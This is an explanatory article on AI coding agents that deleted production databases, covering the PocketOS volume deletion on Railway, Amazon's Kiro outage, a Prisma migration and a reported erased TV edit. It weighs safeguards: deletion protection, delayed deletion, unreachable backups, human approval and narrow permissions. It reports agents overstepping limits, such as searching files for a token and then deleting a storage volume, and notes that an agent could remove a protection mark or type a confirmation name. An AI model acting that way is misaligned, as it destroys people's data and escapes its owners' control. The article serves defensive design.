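Many cloud services let an owner mark a database as protected, and refuse to delete it until someone removes the mark. This prevents accidental deletion. But if the agent's credential also allows it to remove the mark, the agent needs only one more request to delete the database, and it might make that request as an ordinary step towards its goal.

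Delayed deletion lets the request succeed but keeps the data for a while. Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour delay when PocketOS's agent deleted the volume, but requests from programs skipped it. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). Roboflow, a service that trains image-recognition models, keeps deleted items for 30 days and lets a company choose who may delete or restore them, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*. But a user can empty the trash immediately, so an agent with permission to do that could delete the data permanently.

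A delay helps only if someone notices the deletion before the delay ends. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and a team that first noticed on Monday would have missed a 48-hour limit. A delay also covers only the operation it applies to. In the July migration, Prisma emptied the tables inside a database without deleting the database itself, so a delay on deleting volumes wouldn't have helped.

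#### Backups the agent can't reach

Backups cover more kinds of damage, including wrong changes to individual records. They have to be stored where the agent's credential can't delete them. Crane argues that a copy that disappears with the original isn't a backup, and Railway has since started delaying the deletion of backups too.

The age of a backup also matters, since PocketOS's first recovery left a three-month gap. Replit's *Data recovery* describes restoring a production database to an earlier point, with seven days of history on one of its plans. If someone discovers the damage within those seven days, only the changes made after the chosen point are lost.

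#### Approval by a person

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent could type the name, but it couldn't approve the deletion by text message unless it could read the messages on the person's phone.

Amazon responded to the Kiro outage partly by requiring a colleague to review access to production. Approval fatigue is less likely with such reviews than with approvals of an agent's everyday commands, because people rarely need to delete a production database. The approval request should also include the command's consequences. PocketOS would have learned much more from "Delete the production database and its backups?" than from "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?"

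Abdelwahab also promotes Railway's connection for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of operations. These limits rule out some mistakes, but an agent could still use a permitted operation on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that they make it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

### Are these ordinary permission failures?

Amazon's view of the Kiro outage fits the other incidents fairly well. In every case, the agent had a permission its task didn't require, and removing that permission would have prevented the damage whatever the model did. Administrators were limiting permissions and separating test databases from live ones long before language models existed. Anthropic makes a similar point about its phishing exercise, saying that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions.

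Docker disputes Amazon's account of Kiro, arguing that Amazon designed the agent to have all its operator's permissions and that this was not one engineer's mistake. Docker benefits from this argument because it sells the alternative, but Amazon has at least as much reason to blame a user, since it sells both Kiro and the cloud service that failed. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes Amazon's rebuttals as a shift from "informing" to "coping". Amazon denied that AI had caused later outages of its shop but conceded that its systems had let one engineering team's error have "broader impact than it should have".

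The strict version of Amazon's view also leaves out how agents use the permissions they have. A programmer who ran into a mismatched password in a test system would be unlikely to search other files for a token and then delete a storage volume. Abdelwahab writes that agents act faster than people, often don't distinguish production from staging, and tend to continue after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. The last point isn't always true, since the agent in the July migration did stop and report the damage, although the tables were already empty by then.

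An old permission can become more dangerous when a company starts using agents, even if nobody changes it. PocketOS's token could delete the database from the day Crane created it. Describing the problem as a "permission failure" helps identify the remedy, but it doesn't mean that the risk stays the same when a company adopts agents.

Narrower permissions can't prevent every such accident either. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season. Read-only access would have protected the files, but an agent whose job is to edit them needs write access, so its owner has to rely on approval, delayed deletion and backups.
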